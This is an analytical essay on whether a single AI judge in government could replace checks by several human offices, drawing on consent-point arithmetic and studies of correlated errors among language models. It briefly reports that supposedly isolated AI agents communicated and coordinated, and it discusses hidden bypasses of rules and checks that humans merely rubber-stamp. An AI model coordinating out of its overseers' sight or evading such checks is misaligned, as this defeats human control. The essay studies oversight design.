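Every consent point blocks some good plans as well as harmful ones. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, that first appeared in 1973, showed how quickly these losses build up. The programme needed about 70 separate agreements. If each has a 99 per cent chance and none affects the others, the chance of getting all of them is:

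0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

A programme that almost everyone supports would therefore fail about half the time. If each agreement had a 95 per cent chance of being reached, the programme would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time.

This is too pessimistic if officials can try again. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, replied that they can persist after a refusal, combine several requests, scale down the plan or use early agreements to win later ones. Suppose each of the 70 offices has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, and any that refuses is asked once more, with the same chance of agreeing. The second request raises the chance that all 70 agree from under 3 per cent to 84 per cent.

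Consent requirements look better when some plans are harmful. Suppose a plan needs every office's consent, and each office independently passes 95 per cent of good plans and 50 per cent of harmful ones. These figures are also invented.

| Number of offices | Good plans that survive | Harmful plans that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 25% |
| 3 | 86% | 13% |
| 4 | 81% | 6% |
| 5 | 77% | 3% |

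Suppose a government replaces five offices with one AI judge that is exactly as good as one of them. Of every 100 plans, 95 are good and 5 are harmful. The five offices would pass about 73.5 good plans and 0.16 harmful ones. The AI judge would pass about 90.3 good plans and 2.5 harmful ones. The switch adds 16.7 good plans and 2.3 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful plan does less than about seven times as much harm as a good plan does good (16.7 ÷ 2.3).

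For most everyday decisions the single judge would clearly be better, because a badly designed form does not do seven times as much harm as a good one does good. For a programme of secret burglaries or a mistaken war, the five offices would be the better choice. The threshold also depends on how common harmful plans are. If 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, a harmful plan would have to do about 37 times as much harm as a good one does good before the five offices were worth keeping. If 20 per cent are harmful, 1.5 times would be enough.

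When a harmful plan does seven times as much harm as a good plan does good, two or three offices do better than either one or five, which do about equally well. At the same rate of harmful plans, adding a fifth office to the other four is worthwhile only once the harm reaches about 25 times the benefit.

The AI judge might also be better than a single human office, since it could have access to all the government's information. If it still passed 95 per cent of good plans but rejected 80 per cent of harmful ones, the threshold would rise from seven to about 20. It would have to reject about 97 per cent of harmful plans to stop as many as the five offices do together.

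Bowen's point about persistence has the opposite implication here, because repeated requests weaken the check. If a leader can ask each of five offices twice and gets a fresh decision each time, the share of harmful plans that all five approve rises from 3 to 24 per cent. With three attempts at each office it reaches 51 per cent, which makes the five offices no better a check than one office asked once. In 2025, for example, the IRS agreed to share tax data with ICE after earlier saying that it could not.

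### When human offices agree too easily

The calculation treats the five offices as independent, but real offices share a president, legal advice and often the same intelligence reports. To see how much this matters, suppose that all five follow one common judgement on some plans and decide independently on the rest. The share of plans on which they follow the common judgement equals the correlation between any two offices' decisions, which ranges from 0 when they always decide independently to 1 when they always agree.

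| Correlation between offices | Good plans that survive all five | Harmful plans that survive all five | Share of harmful plans one AI must reject to match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 13% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |

If the offices' judgments have even a modest correlation of 0.2, four times as many harmful plans get through as when they are independent. The human check may therefore be much weaker than the number of offices suggests, and an AI judge would not need to be as exceptional to match it.

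In this model the threshold of seven stays the same, because offices that follow a common judgement also block fewer good plans. It changes if the offices agree only on harmful plans. Agencies might all accept a President's illegal plan out of loyalty and still quarrel over ordinary business. With a correlation of 0.5 on harmful plans alone, they would pass 27 per cent of harmful plans and only 77 per cent of good ones. The single judge would then be better unless a harmful plan did more than about 14 times as much harm as a good one did good. The Huston Plan came close to this pattern, since three of the four agency directors accepted the report and Hoover objected.

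### Whether several AIs could restore the check

A government could try to restore a second opinion by using models from different companies. This would work well only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

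The same study simulated the effect on people who apply to several organisations. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models' agreement was not always a mistake. But if one agency's AI wrongly judged someone to be a fraud, the next agency's AI could make the same error, even if the two agencies used different models.

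Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models adds to one. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The value of the panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

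Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

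People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. But Kohli drew answers at random from the pooled responses rather than following ten real people across many questions, so the estimate may miss habits that particular people share. The judges were also not officials who had worked together for years and read the same briefings.

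More recent models may be worse in this respect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs they were right about 92 per cent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. On a set of safety questions they were less accurate, and the correlation was 0.60.

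These "effective votes" describe how much evidence a panel provides. They do not directly predict what would happen if each model had a veto, but the earlier model of consent gives a rough estimate. If three judges each passed half of the harmful plans and all three had to approve, 13 per cent would get through if the judges were independent, and about 34 per cent if their correlation were 0.56. One judge would let 50 per cent through, so the correlation removes more than half of the improvement expected from three independent judges. Nobody has shown that the correlation would be the same when models judge government plans.

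Mixing different kinds of model helped. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading models were worth about 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small ones doubled this to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time, so they might block many good plans if each of them had a veto. On the first set of questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was also slightly more accurate (93 per cent) than a vote of all eleven (92 per cent).

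These models were all trying to answer correctly. A leader who wants a harmful plan approved creates a different problem, because he could give every model the same instructions or replace any model that objects. Models from different companies would then agree because the same person controlled them, however different their training. Preventing the models from coordinating with each other may also be harder than it sounds. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and worked together.

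Several AIs are therefore more likely to restrain a leader if they work for different institutions. Congress, the courts or a state government could each have a system that the President could not instruct or switch off. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what tools the courts would need to keep up with an executive branch that uses AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems, and treats the most powerful systems as separate centres of power. That may suit systems that act with little supervision, but in Rozenshtein's scenario the AI extends the President's power, so the important separation is between the people who control the systems.

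### Law-following AI

Another remedy is for developers to train the AI itself to refuse illegal orders, much as they already train models to refuse some dangerous requests. Rozenshtein lists this "law-following AI" among his possible solutions, and legal scholars including O'Keefe have developed the idea. It partly answers the objection to obedient agents, because a president could get fast, well-informed help only with lawful plans.

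Such a system might have prevented much of the unlawful disclosure at the IRS by rejecting requests in which ICE gave no usable address. A much simpler program could have done this too, but the agency's leaders had not required the check.

It was harder to tell whether the law allowed requests for addresses alone, because even the IRS had found the text ambiguous. A law-following AI would have needed to choose an interpretation, and the administration would have wanted it to use the one its own lawyers preferred. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether the government needs to reform the Justice Department office that issues binding legal opinions to the executive branch. Without an outside source of legal interpretation, the AI might follow the law as the President described it.

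Goldsmith argued that an elected president whose AI obeyed the law would not be a dictator. Rozenshtein replied that nobody is yet sure how to build such an AI, and that Congress might lack the will or the constitutional power to require it. A president could also veto the requirement. If it became law, inspectors would have to confirm that the system in use was the one they had tested and that nobody had added a hidden way around the rules.

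Even a system that followed the law perfectly would not replace every check, because officials can make disastrous decisions legally. Congress had authorised the use of force against Iraq, and the specialists who disputed the claim about the aluminium tubes were challenging the evidence, not the war's legality.

### Keeping some human consent

A government could also use one AI delegate for most work but require human consent from separate offices for a few decisions. The calculation suggests that this requirement is most valuable when a bad decision would do far more harm than a good one would do good, especially if nobody can reverse it. Sending confidential records to another agency, putting someone under surveillance and using military force are obvious candidates. Requiring several signatures on every routine payment would mostly add delay.

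If one AI judge and two human offices were each as accurate as the invented offices above and decided independently, only 13 per cent of harmful plans would pass all three, along with 86 per cent of good ones. But people who see an AI's recommendation hundreds of times a day may stop examining it. If each human office studied only one plan in five and approved the rest unread, about 40 per cent of harmful plans would pass, which is not much better than the 50 per cent the AI would approve alone.

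Rozenshtein warns that rules requiring a person to approve AI decisions could become rubber stamps in this way. Asking the human offices to record their own view before they see the AI's would help, at least for the few decisions that justify the time. Auditors could also insert test cases with known faults to check whether people were still reading what they approved.

To serve as a check, the offices would need power and knowledge of their own. An official whom the President can dismiss for refusing is a weak check, and one who gets all his facts from the AI can seldom show that it is wrong. The FDIC had its own money at stake in Washington Mutual and built its own model of the bank's losses. To keep that kind of independence, the government would have to keep paying for experts and records that duplicate some of the AI's work, the expense that a single delegate was supposed to save.
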